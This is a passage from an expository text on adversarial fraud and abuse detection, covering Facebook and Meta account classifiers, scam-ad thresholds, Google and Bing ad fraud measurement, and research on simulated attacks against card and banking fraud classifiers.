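Xu and colleagues report that attackers had sometimes adapted to Facebook's earlier detection systems within hours. The researchers saw no sign of adaptation after Facebook introduced the new classifier. Over one month, its precision stayed at 97% or higher, the share of abusive accounts on the site did not rise, and the classifier's contribution did not shrink.

The recall figures are better evidence than the precision figures of whether attackers evaded the classifier. Accounts that evade it are never flagged, so evasion may not lower precision. The daily random samples include accounts that the classifier missed. Averaged over three days, they give the share of abusive accounts to within about 0.15 percentage points, assuming the reviewers labelled the accounts correctly. The classifier was reducing that share by 1.4 points, so the samples would have revealed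 sudden, widespread evasion.

The system ran for more than two years, but the published series covers only one month, so it would not show whether attackers had adapted earlier. If some had learned to evade the classifier before that month, their accounts would have been among the 3.8% throughout, and the line would still have been flat. Facebook also retrained the classifier regularly, so the stable results could mean that retraining kept up with attackers who were still adapting.

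The lack of reports from Facebook's staff adds little evidence that attackers did not adapt. Engineers can easily notice an attack that disappears and returns in a new form within hours, but a gradual shift to accounts that the classifier misses might look like ordinary variation. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the neural network makes the classifier's decisions hard to interpret, so engineers would have had trouble working out why it was missing an account.

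Attackers could also have switched to stolen accounts. A stolen account has real friends and groups and years of history, so an attacker gets a convincing set of neighbours without building one. The classifier does look for stolen accounts, but it had about 780,000 rough labels for them, compared with 30 million for fake accounts. Xu and colleagues give results only for all kinds of abuse combined, so a move from fake accounts to stolen ones could have left the total unchanged while increasing the harm from each account.

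The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that attackers did not defeat the classifier quickly during the month Facebook measured. That is still better than the company's experience with earlier systems. Features drawn from an account's neighbours probably helped, since an attacker can't change them by rewording a message.

### Choosing the response

Stein said in a 2011 talk that the form of the response was very important, as well as its speed. Facebook could already choose among blocks, CAPTCHAs, password resets, codes sent by text message and other measures, but engineers usually wrote the rules for choosing. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta, Facebook's parent company, that learns which response to use.

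The system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from their results. For each suspicious account, it predicts how much abuse and how much cost to users would follow each possible response, then looks for the lowest value of

predicted abuse + w × predicted cost,

where w sets how much the cost counts.

Suppose Meta suspects an account of scraping, which means using a program to copy other people's data. If Meta does nothing, it expects 1,000 scraping requests and no loss of normal use. If it shows a CAPTCHA, it expects 300 requests and the loss of 0.1 days of normal use, allowing for the chance that the user is honest. If it disables the account, it expects no requests and the loss of 2 days. When w is 200, each lost day counts as much as 200 requests. The totals are then 1,000, 320 and 400, so the system chooses the CAPTCHA, which has the lowest total.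 When w is 100, the totals are 1,000, 310 and 200, so it disables the account. The real system measures several kinds of loss and automatically adjusts their weights to keep each within a set limit.

The system's predictions are uncertain, so it draws a random value from the plausible range for each response and chooses the response with the best value. This means it sometimes tries a response that looks second best. Without such trials, it could not discover that an old response had become more effective or that a new one was worth using.

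In 2023 Wilson and colleagues compared the system with hand-written rules on Instagram and Facebook. They took accounts that classifiers had flagged as automated and randomly assigned half to each method. The table gives scraping requests per account over 14 days, weighted by how much personal information they returned.

| Site | Accounts in each group | Hand-written rules | Learned responses | Change |
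|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | about 546,000 | 16,700 | 6,830 | −59% |
| Facebook | about 495,000 | 3,540 | 3,380 | −4.5% |

Much of the difference between the two sites comes from their old rules. Instagram's rule disabled accounts that scored above a threshold, while Facebook's rules also considered the account's age, its general abuse score and whether it had recently been through a recovery process. The 59% therefore partly reflects how crude Instagram's old rule was. Wilson and colleagues had also put more work into the Instagram version of the new system.

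They found no significant harm to users on either site, judging by the number of days accounts were active and the number of bug reports. But they set the thresholds for entering the experiment so that about 90% of flagged accounts would be automated, and averages over such a group could easily hide harm to the honest minority. If a tenth of the accounts belonged to honest people, and their activity fell by 10%, the group's average would change by only about 1%.

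### What a response teaches the attacker

One response became less effective during the trials. In March 2023 Wilson and colleagues added a warning that users had to acknowledge before doing anything else on Instagram. It reduced scraping by 15% in a two-week experiment. The system initially chose it 13% of the time, but only 4% of the time a month later. Some scrapers were resuming almost immediately after the warning appeared, which suggests they had programmed their software to get past it. Scraping still fell by 24% over that month, but this comparison had no control group.

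The system made the change without any information about why the warning had stopped working. Similarly, when a bug left some users stuck in a check that asked for photos of their face, the system stopped selecting that check within two days.

What an attacker learns depends on the response. An immediate block shows that the last action went too far, so a service can find a daily limit by continuing until Instagram blocks an action. A warning or CAPTCHA shows that the account is under suspicion and gives the attacker a specific obstacle to practise on. Removal a day later gives the same information as a block, but only to an attacker who goes back to check.

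Delay also slows down systematic probing. In one version of Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters, finding a disguise took about 25,000 tests. If the attacker had to wait a day for each result before choosing the next test, the search would take about 68 years. Attackers can shorten this by testing many accounts in parallel, but they have to pay for the accounts.

Meta's system doesn't count this information as a cost. It judges each response by the abuse and the costs over a fixed period, so it may choose an immediate block over a concealed response that would work for longer. In the 2023 experiments, every available response except doing nothing was visible to whoever was running the account. Wilson and colleagues suggest training the system on longer-term results, which might favour responses that attackers are slower to understand. This would require following the same attackers for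 months, even when they abandoned their old accounts and opened new ones.

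## Scam advertisements, human review and the threshold for blocking

Scam advertisers bring a social network revenue, unlike scrapers and fake accounts, which cost it money. Blocking scam ads protects users but gives up that revenue, and a company that blocks an honest business by mistake loses a customer. Search engines face the same conflict.

### Automatic blocking and expert review

*Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes the system Google used to detect ads for counterfeit goods, phishing pages, malware and impossible weight-loss plans. Google had millions of advertisers, whose ads linked to billions of web pages. It considered both missed scams and wrongly blocked ads too serious to accept more of one in exchange for fewer of the other.

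Many models scored each ad. If their combined prediction was confident enough, the system blocked or allowed the ad automatically. Human experts could review the doubtful ones. Google could therefore use a strict threshold for blocking ads, which kept precision high, and a looser one for sending them to human review, which kept recall high.

For the hardest kinds of harmful ad, Google used two models in sequence. The first removed the vast majority of harmless ads, and the second looked for one kind of harm among the rest. Suppose one ad in 1,000 is harmful, and the first model passes on 98% of the harmful ads and 5% of the others. About one in 50 of the ads that reach the second model is then harmful, so the second model can have much higher precision at the same false positive rate.

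Experts could also write their own rules, which accounted for less than 4% of the system's impact but let Google respond within minutes of discovering a new attack. The system monitored these rules and removed any that stopped working. Google often needed only a few dozen labelled examples to train a model on a new kind of harmful ad, if it chose the examples that the model classified with the least confidence.

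### Choosing which ads the experts see

Google had tried cheap online workers, but their labels were not good enough, so it relied on a limited number of trained experts. It needed them to judge doubtful ads, provide training examples, notice new trends, check widely seen ads, and measure the system's precision and recall. An ad useful for one of these purposes may not help with another.

The system divided the ads in each language into new ads, recently blocked ads and other running ads, then sorted each group into bins by their estimated probability of being harmful. Google could decide how many ads to send to reviewers from each bin. Ads with middling probabilities were the most useful for training, while high-probability ads that were still running were probably scams that the system had missed. Taking a few ads from every bin ensured that every kind of ad got some review.

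Suppose a million ads are running, and 10,000 of them have high scores. Experts check 500 of the high-scoring ads and find 200 that are harmful, then check 500 of the other 990,000 and find one. Scaling up each result gives an estimate of 4,000 + 1,980, or about 6,000 harmful ads. If the experts had checked 1,000 ads chosen at random, they would have found only about six that were harmful. The estimate is still fragile, because without the one harmful ad in the second group it would have been 4,000.

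Within each bin, Google favoured ads with many views but did not ignore the rest. An ad with wᵢ views received a priority

qᵢ = wᵢ / pᵢ,

where pᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The system selected the k ads with the highest priorities. When it estimated totals, it counted each selected ad as having max(wᵢ, τ) views, where τ is the highest priority among the ads it did not select.

For example, four ads have 100,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 views, and their random numbers are 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4. Their priorities are 200,000, 2,500, 10,000 and 1,250. If experts can check two ads, they check the first and the third. The first counts as 100,000 views and the third as 2,500, because it also represents the unchecked ads. The estimated total is 102,500 views, close to the true 103,500.

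Compared with drawing a separate sample for each purpose, this method increased the experts' "effective impact" by 50% and produced unbiased measurements about ten times faster, at no extra cost. Sculley and colleagues don't define impact, so the 50% increase is harder to interpret than the gain in speed.

Google trained its models on the experts' labels, so it also had to check those labels. More senior experts re-rated a sample of each reviewer's decisions, and a separate group of senior experts checked those results. Google also ran large surveys of ordinary people, in case its paid experts had come to see ads differently from users. The survey responses agreed strongly with the experts' ratings.

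These checks were independent of the original reviewers but not of Google. Sculley and colleagues also rescaled the precision and recall in their charts to hide the real values. Their paper can show that one design worked better than another, but not how many harmful ads reached users.

### Fraudulent advertisers on Bing

DeBlasio, Guha and colleagues from the University of California San Diego and Microsoft studied two years of records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Their 2017 paper, *Exploring the Dynamics of Search Advertiser Fraud*, reports that more than a third of new advertiser accounts each day were fraudulent, rising to more than half near the end of that period.

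Half of the fraudulent accounts lasted less than a day. Bing shut down 35% before they showed any ads. Most of the others lasted less than eight hours after their first ad, and 90% of the shutdowns came within four days of that ad.

But a typical account's short life is a poor guide to the total harm, because the top 10% of fraudulent advertisers received more than 95% of the clicks. In one quarter, 134 of them spent more than $10,000 each and 14 spent more than $100,000. The records include what fraudsters spent but not what they earned. Fraud cost Microsoft more than $10 million in a typical month, partly because some advertisers paid with stolen cards.

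The biggest spenders were hard to distinguish from honest advertisers. They showed ads at similar rates, and some paid very large bills for long periods, which suggests that they were not using stolen cards. Eleven of the 14 sold technical support by phone, charging callers hundreds of dollars. Bing had allowed such sellers to advertise as long as they did not falsely claim a connection with another company. When it banned all ads for third-party technical support, their spending collapsed. The researchers saw no other change in the two years with such a dramatic effect. They concluded that better detection of unusual behaviour would now bring diminishing returns, and that bans on particular products would do more. Such bans also exclude any honest firms that sell those products.

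DeBlasio and colleagues counted an advertiser as fraudulent only if Bing had shut it down, so the lifetimes cover only accounts that Bing caught. They used old data to give Bing time to find the rest, but still thought their figures might understate fraudulent activity by a factor of two or more.

### Measuring abuse when attackers react

David Freeman, a Facebook researcher who had led anti-abuse teams at LinkedIn, gave two talks on the difficulties of anti-abuse work. In *You Can't Just Turn the Crank* (Freeman, 2018), he listed testing new models against opponents among the problems that make the work unlike a textbook exercise. In *The Abuse Uncertainty Principle* (Freeman, 2020), he argued that detecting and blocking abusers is easier than finding out whether they are there.

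The number of scam ads a classifier catches is a poor measure of how well it works. Suppose it blocks 800 of 1,000 scam ads one month and 400 the next. Scammers may have submitted only 500 ads the second month, in which case the classifier still caught 80% and missed 100. Or they may have submitted 2,000 ads in a new style, in which case it caught only 20% and missed 1,600.

DeBlasio and colleagues report that fraudulent activity on Bing nearly halved over the two years of their study, but their measure includes only accounts that Bing detected within 90 days of the activity. The figure would also have fallen if fraudsters had learned to evade detection for longer than that.

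Companies often compare two versions of a product by randomly assigning users to one or the other. When the product is a classifier, attackers can spoil the comparison by moving to the weaker version. Suppose an ad company assigns half its advertiser accounts to an old model that blocks 60% of scam ads, and the other half to a new model that blocks 80%. The scammers have accounts in both halves and submit 2,000 ads in total. They soon notice which accounts get more ads through.

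| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Scam ads submitted at first | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scam ads that get through | 400 | 200 |
| Scam ads submitted after scammers move | 1,800 | 200 |
| Scam ads blocked | 1,080 | 160 |
| Scam ads that get through | 720 | 40 |

The new model now seems to reduce scams by 94% when the company counts the ads that get through, but it seems much worse than the old one when the company counts the ads blocked. It actually lets through half as many of the same ads as the old model would. The company will gain only that reduction when it applies the new model to everyone, because scammers will no longer be able to use the half still covered by the old model. They may then learn to evade the new one.

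The same effect could have exaggerated the 59% fall in scraping that Wilson and colleagues measured on Instagram. If scrapers with accounts in both groups moved work to the accounts under the old rules, scraping would have risen in one group as it fell in the other. A company can reduce the problem by assigning whole countries or known networks of accounts to one model, but this leaves far fewer units to compare.

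### Running the new model silently

Engineers can instead let the new model score every ad while the old one still makes the decisions. Attackers can't react to a model that has no effect on them. Reviewers need to check only a sample of the ads on which the two models disagree. If each model flags 1,000 ads a day and they agree on 800, each flags 200 that the other doesn't. If 30% of the old model's 200 and 60% of the new model's 200 are harmful, switching models would catch 60 more harmful ads a day and wrongly block 60 fewer good ones.

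Testing a new model silently, without letting it block ads, favours it over the old one, because scammers have spent months learning to get past the old model and have never had a reason to evade the new one. Part of the new model's advantage will disappear once it starts blocking ads, and the test can't measure how much. Engineers can use the test to reject a bad model safely, then release a promising one gradually and measure how much abuse remains.

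### Estimating how much abuse remains

Prevalence is the share of all cases, or of everything users see, that is abusive. A company can measure it by having people label a random sample of all cases, as Facebook did with user accounts. For ads, the sample should give more weight to those with more views, since one scam ad may reach a million people while another reaches nobody.

If the true prevalence is P and reviewers label n cases, the standard error of the estimate is

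√(P(1 − P)/n).

When 0.1% of cases are abusive, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 10 abusive ones, give or take 6. To measure the prevalence to within a tenth of its value, the company would have to label about 384,000 cases. Google's bins reduce that number somewhat if the scores are informative.

Measured rates of abuse also depend on the reviewers. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to better reviewer training and a change in how reviewers work. Scam ads are even harder to label, because some advertisers show Meta's checks a harmless page and show customers a different one.

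Freeman also proposed an "Abuse Uncertainty Principle", under which a company can use a metric for measurement or detection, but not both. For example, user reports may be a reasonable measure of how many scam ads people see. But if the company removes every ad as soon as someone reports it, reports will fall even if unrecognised scams are as common as before. Google's sampling seems to break this rule, since it used labels from the same experts to train its models and to measure them. The sampling can still work if engineers test each model only on labels they did not use to train it, as Google did with each retrained model.

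### The threshold as a business decision

Good measurements can tell a company how many scammers and honest advertisers it would ban at each threshold, but not which threshold to choose. Suppose an advertiser brings in revenue R, and an honest one is worth a further G in future business. A fraudulent one does harm H to users, and the company bears a share k of that harm through fines, compensation and lost users. If the probability of fraud is p, the company does better by banning the advertiser when

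p > (R + G) / (G + kH).

If R and G are each $1,000 and H is $20,000, a company that bears all the harm should ban advertisers whose probability of fraud exceeds 9.5%. With no change in the classifier's accuracy, the threshold rises to 67% if the company bears a tenth of the harm, and to about 95% if it bears 5.5%. At 5% or less, it never pays to ban anyone.

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described a cache of internal Meta documents in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the article with later ones. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% probability of fraud. If those probabilities were accurate, then for every 100 advertisers scored at 90%, Meta let 90 fraudsters continue in order to avoid banning 10 honest businesses.

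Meta charged suspected fraudsters more to win its ad auctions if they fell below the threshold for blocking. Meta intended these "penalty bids" to make scams less profitable and less visible, though they also recovered some of the lost revenue. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. Higher prices may not deter the worst offenders, however. In the Bing study, the fraudsters who spent the most already paid more per click than almost anyone else, and a fraudster using a stolen card doesn't care about the price.

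Other rules also favoured revenue. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes. For ads bought through its main Chinese agencies, Meta kept suspicious ads running until a person had reviewed them, which could take days. According to one document, this gave scammers enough time to achieve their aims. Human review can therefore protect advertisers while exposing users to scams if the ad stays up during the review.

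In the first half of 2025, according to a document, the team that vetted advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this was not a hard limit. Meta also planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and other banned ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That plan would be hard to reconcile with a strict limit unless honest advertisers bought most of the vacated ad space.

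The 10.1%, about $16 billion, was Meta's own projection. Stone called it "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said the documents gave a selective view of Meta's efforts.

The clearest evidence that the amount of fraud depended on Meta's choices comes from China. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese revenue. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had ordered staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

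### Regulators and courts

Regulators can change a company's threshold by making the company bear more of the harm. Taiwan required Meta to verify every advertiser's identity and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. In Meta's tests in markets with such rules, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%, but its systems showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead. Mobile Marketing Reads reports that Meta now aims to get 90% of its ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70%.

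After the first Reuters article, two US senators called for federal investigations, the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, and the European Commission asked it for information about scam ads. Santa Clara County in California also sued. In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first state to sue, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. The state alleges that Meta deceived consumers about its efforts to stop scams, and seeks penalties and a court order.

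Private plaintiffs have had difficulty suing Meta over scam ads. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that a federal judge dismissed two proposed class actions over nearly $30 million in investor losses because federal securities law barred the claims. Stanciuc's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (2026) describes another case, over investment ads that used real advisers' faces, in which Meta has invoked Section 230, a US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what others post. In a filing described in MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users. No classifier can catch all such content, but that doesn't settle whether 95% was a reasonable threshold.

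### Why removals do not measure what remains

EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Removed 8.3 Billion Ads* (2026) give Google's totals for all kinds of violation.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ads blocked or removed | 5.1 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Advertiser accounts suspended | 39.2 million | 24.9 million |

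The number of ads Google blocked rose by 63% while the number of accounts it suspended fell by 36%, which could suggest either stricter or more lenient enforcement. *Google blocked record 8.3 billion ads in 2025* (Gülen, 2026) attributes the difference to a shift from suspending accounts to blocking individual ads, and part of the rise in blocked ads to scammers' use of generative AI. For example, suspending a scammer after one blocked ad adds one to each total, whereas blocking that ad and 50 later variations without suspending the account adds 51 blocked ads and no suspensions. Google also reports an 80% fall in wrongful suspensions, a benefit that neither total shows.

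Scams account for only part of these totals. Google removed more than 602 million ads and suspended 4 million accounts associated with scams in 2025, according to its *Ads Safety Report*. Meta removed over 159 million scam ads that year and 10.9 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres, according to its *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026). These figures don't show which company has fewer scam ads left on its platforms, because each depends on how many scam ads people submitted and what the company counts as a scam ad.

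Google says that it caught more than 99% of violating ads before anyone saw them, and Meta says that it removed 159 million scam ads, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Neither percentage can include scam ads that the company never identified. Meta's internal estimate of 15 billion high-risk scam ads a day comes closer to measuring what users face, but it counts every time an ad is shown, so it can't be compared with the number of ads removed.

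User reports come from people who saw the ads. Meta says in *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) that reports of scam ads fell by more than half in 15 months. Scams may have become rarer or harder to recognize, or people may have stopped bothering to report them. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scammers' messages.

Japanese regulators tried to measure the problem by searching Meta's public library of ads. Reuters reports that Meta's staff identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads they found. Eventually, they went four days without finding any. Stone said this was not misleading, because the ads disappeared from Meta's platforms too. But because Meta was deleting the scam ads these searches found, the searches no longer measured how many there were. A scam ad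 that avoided those search terms could keep running, and a regulator who repeated the searches would not find it.

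## Testing fraud detectors by attacking them

A defender can find a classifier's weaknesses by attacking it before opponents do. This practice developed gradually in email filtering. In the early 2000s John Graham-Cumming, the developer of POPFile, kept a public catalogue of tricks he had seen in spam, which helped other programmers check their filters. The catalogue contained only tricks that spammers had already used, but in 2004 he attacked his own filter to look for new ones. The game model of the same year calculated what a spammer would do next.

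Some organisations, including AI companies, now employ or invite red teams to attack their systems and report what they find. Fraud researchers often use a program instead. This simulated fraudster can try thousands of payments on a copy of the classifier without costing anyone money.

### Attack, label, retrain

Defenders can use simulated attacks to improve a classifier as well as to test it:

1. Train the classifier on labelled cases.
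2. Let the simulated opponent look for a disguise for each malicious case that gets past the classifier and is worth its cost.
3. Add every new disguise to the training data, labelled as malicious.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the opponent finds nothing new.

Unlike the labels for real card fraud, these are immediate and correct, because the defender knows that the simulated opponent created the cases.

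Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, worked out what this loop achieves. The defender wants to minimise the loss under attack,

Σ loss(x), over legitimate cases + Σ loss(O(x)), over malicious cases,

where O(x) is the disguise that the opponent would choose for case x. (The full formula also penalises large weights.) This is hard to minimise directly, because every change to the classifier changes the disguises. An earlier method that tried could handle only 10 to 30 features.

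When the loop stops, the training data already contain every disguise that the simulated opponent would use against the final classifier. The training loss therefore includes the loss under attack, plus losses on the original malicious cases and earlier disguises. Those additional losses can't be negative, so the loss under attack can't exceed the training loss, which ordinary learning methods can reduce. The proof requires the defender to keep all the old disguises. In the 2004 game, the filter discarded them and the game never stabilized.

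In practice, the retraining loop stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. Li and colleagues tested it on email from the energy company Enron, using the frequencies of 2,000 words as features. Ordinary classifiers did badly when disguises were easy to make, while the retrained ones stayed accurate however easy or hard disguises were. Retraining did not significantly reduce accuracy on unaltered cases, although the main test of this used handwritten digits instead of email.

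The guarantee covers only the training data and the opponent that the defender simulated. Real spammers may find better disguises than the simulated opponent, or they may be less capable. In one experiment, people who tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter were much less successful than the automated attacks. Li and colleagues conclude that automated attacks probably overstate the risk in many settings. But the experiment is weak evidence about professional spammers, who have more time and more to gain than volunteers.

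### A fraudster who learns from declined payments

In 2017, three students at the University of Virginia, Frankie Zeager, Aksheetha Sridhar and Nathan Fogal, applied game theory to card fraud. They worked out which strategy would get the most fraudulent payments past a classifier, assumed that fraudsters would use it next, and retrained the classifier to catch it. *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments*, a follow-up by Mead, Lewris and colleagues at the same university, reports that the retrained classifiers did better than unchanged ones.

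The follow-up replaced the calculating fraudster with one who learns by trial and error. Mead and colleagues trained a classifier on samples from nearly 86 million card payments, then let a reinforcement learning program use 200 simulated stolen cards, one after another. Each card cost the program $50. A small purchase earned $5 and a large one earned $50. A card stopped working after one refusal or five purchases.

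The defender's only countermeasure was to change the classifier's threshold at random from time to time. When the threshold never changed, the program soon found the best strategy and kept using it. When the threshold changed every 64 cards, the program captured a smaller share of the money it could have made, and changes every 32 or 16 cards reduced that share further. Changing it more often than that brought no clear further benefit.

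This supports Lowd and Meek's hope that defenders can change a filter faster than attackers can learn it, and suggests that beyond some point changing it even faster brings no further benefit. But the figure of 16 cards means little outside the experiment. The program chose only between a small and a large purchase, while a real fraudster also chooses the shop, the place and the exact amount. The classifier was also weak. It used three features and would rank a random fraud above a random legitimate payment only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also counted only the fraudster's gains, leaving out the additional honest customers a bank declines whenever it lowers its threshold to confuse fraudsters.

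### Simulated fraud at an Italian bank

Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano have tested more realistic models for online bank transfers. In *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (2018), Carminati, Polino and colleagues built a simulated fraudster that imitates customers' habits, and showed on data from one of Italy's largest banks that such attacks are feasible.

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) compared six classifiers. The dataset contained about a million real transfers made between 2012 and 2015. The real frauds had been removed, and the researchers added artificial ones with the help of banking experts, amounting to about 1% of the transfers.

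The attacker with the least knowledge knew nothing about the classifier, but had an older collection of the same bank's transfers and a month of each victim's payment history, and could make transfers from the victim's account. The table compares the share of ordinary artificial frauds each classifier missed with the share of this attacker's frauds it missed. The ranges cover three strategies.

| Classifier | Ordinary frauds missed | Attacker's frauds missed |
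|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% |
| Random forest combined with an anomaly detector | 10% | 54–84% |
| XGBoost, another method based on decision trees | 6% | 80–87% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% |
| Banksealer, the bank's own system | 88% | 75–95% |

The random forest caught nearly all ordinary frauds (first column), so most of its failures under attack (second column) must come from the attacker's adaptation. Banksealer missed most frauds of both kinds, so its result is weak evidence that adaptation helps the attacker. The researchers could not tune it as they had tuned the others, and its existing settings mainly treated transfers from abroad as suspicious.

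Knowing which features the classifier used helped the attacker only a little. The neural network, for example, missed 85% to 93% of attacks. An attacker with a perfect copy of the classifier always escaped detection, but the experiment was designed to produce that result.

A classifier can miss most fraudulent transfers and still detect most attacks. If it has a 38% chance of catching each transfer, and the chances are independent, it has an 85% chance of catching at least one of four. The random forest caught at least one transfer in 68% to 93% of the victims' accounts. Carminati and colleagues think this risk of detection, together with the difficulty of obtaining a bank's data, would make the attack unattractive to real criminals.

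### Retraining while the attack continues

The 2020 study did not retrain the classifiers during the attack. *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, a 2023 study from the same university by Paladini, Monti and colleagues, retrained its classifiers every week or every two weeks for two months. Any fraud that got through entered the training data labelled "legitimate", so the attack was also a form of poisoning.

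The simulated attacker stole from 30 customers at a time. When the attacker had limited knowledge of the classifier, 49% to 83% of the frauds succeeded, and the total stolen averaged between €42,000 and €388,000, depending on the classifier and the attacker's strategy. Retraining every week instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference in most tests, and more frequent retraining helps little if the newest frauds are mislabeled.

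The simulation exaggerates this problem, because it protects a customer only when the classifier catches a fraud. The totals range from €1,400 to €13,000 per customer. Many real customers would notice such a loss within two months, and their complaints would stop the theft and correct the labels.

Paladini and colleagues then tried a version of the attack-and-retrain loop. Before each retraining, they altered real transfers, keeping the amounts and times but changing details that a thief could not easily copy, such as the recipient and the internet connection. If the classifier classified an altered transfer as legitimate, they added it to the training data labeled as fraud. The table shows how much this reduced the money stolen, averaged over three strategies.

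| Classifier | Attacker knows nothing about it | Attacker knows its features and retraining schedule | Attacker knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99% | 100% | 76% |
| Random forest | 93% | 83% | 70% |
| Support vector machine | 91% | 86% | 73% |
| Logistic regression | 75% | 72% | 56% |
| Neural network | 57% | 65% | 35% |
| Random forest with anomaly detector | 6% | 56% | 24% |

The defence helped the last classifier least, and an attacker using one of the strategies stole 32% more from it than before. The defence worked mainly by catching the first fraud against a customer. If it missed that fraud, later ones against the same customer were harder to stop.

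It also increased false positives by 13% to 83%. A bank that wrongly flags 5,000 transfers a week would wrongly flag roughly 670 to 4,100 more. Li and colleagues found no such drawback, perhaps because handwritten digits are easier to tell apart than a customer's transfers and a thief's imitations of them.

The same team designed the attack and the defence, and the defence relies on knowing which details the attacker can control. The team also tested two general defences that do not use this knowledge, anomaly detection and a training method from image recognition, but neither consistently reduced the losses. The loop's success therefore depends heavily on how well the defender has guessed what the attacker can do.

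### Why attacks on images suit card fraud badly

Daniele Lunghi, a researcher at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, argues that most standard attack algorithms start from an assumption that doesn't fit fraud detection. Researchers developed them for image recognition, where an attacker can usually change any pixel a little. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that fraud classifiers use features that each combine many payments and depend on how the customer has used the account.

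Suppose one feature is a customer's average payment over the past month, and the customer has made 20 payments averaging €50. A thief who spends €500 raises the average to about €71. The thief can't set the average to a chosen value, and they can't calculate it without seeing the other 20 payments.

The 2020 Milan study supports the objection. Carminati and colleagues tried three attack methods from image recognition, under the generous assumption that an insider could set the combined features directly. Two of the methods fooled their target model more than 98% of the time, but only 16% of their successes carried over to a different model. The third fooled its target 12% of the time, and 9% of its successes carried over. However, *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) adapts these methods to fraud data, with limits on which fields the attacker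 can change.

The objection also limits how far the Milan results apply to card fraud. A criminal with malicious software on a customer's computer can read the account's history, but someone who buys a stolen card number usually can't.

Lunghi and colleagues also doubt that fraudsters could poison a card classifier, because card companies process so many payments. In the Milan tests, when the attacker had limited knowledge and there was no defence, the frauds that entered the training data made up at most about 2.4 in every 10,000 transfers. These frauds may have helped the attacker more by changing the victims' payment histories than by changing the classifier, since a recipient the victim has paid before looks less suspicious.

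In a doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) uses real industrial data to model a fraudster whose choices depend only on what a fraudster can know, such as which card was stolen and what payments they have already made with it. Lunghi, Paldino and colleagues (2023) had used this approach to generate artificial frauds for training classifiers, treating successive frauds as a process that develops over time. According to the thesis, classifiers trained on such frauds did about as well as those trained with the best existing methods of generating artificial examples.

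It may be more useful for testing. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), also part of Lunghi's thesis, presents a simulated card fraudster that uses reinforcement learning and needs only limited knowledge. In tests on real and synthetic data, it was the most effective attack on card fraud classifiers, though there were few others to compare it with because only a handful of earlier studies had attacked such classifiers.

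### Testing in the order of time

A test can make a classifier look stronger than it is if the training data contain information from the future. Suppose fraudsters run a new campaign of 200 payments in March. If engineers split the year's payments at random into equal training and test sets, about half of the campaign goes into the training data, and the classifier easily recognises the rest. A real bank would have had no examples of the campaign when it began.

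Engineers avoid this by training only on cases from before the test period. They also have to leave out labels that arrived after that period began. For example, if a customer made a payment on 1 March and disputed it on 1 April, engineers can't use that label to train a classifier tested on payments from 15 March. Simulated attacks that imitate customers should also use only the payment histories available at the time.

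There is useful evidence on time-ordered testing from a related field, the detection of malicious Android apps. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) uses apps from 2008 to 2020 and compares three approaches:

- training and testing on apps from the same year
- training on one year and testing on later years without updates
- retraining on all the data accumulated so far and testing on later years

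The study tested seven kinds of classifier, each with two sets of features. Declared features, such as the permissions an app requests, come from the app's files. Behavioural features are counts of the requests the app makes to the operating system while running. The simulated attack made small changes to these features. The table gives the results for apps run on real phones, including a variant retrained on only the last three years of data. The last column is the accuracy lost under attack compared with same-year testing, in percentage points.

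| Features and updates | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Loss compared with same-year testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared, no updates | 86.1% | 59.6% | 9.6 |
| Declared, all past data | 87.4% | 61.5% | 1.4 |
| Declared, last three years | 86.0% | 53.0% | 6.8 |
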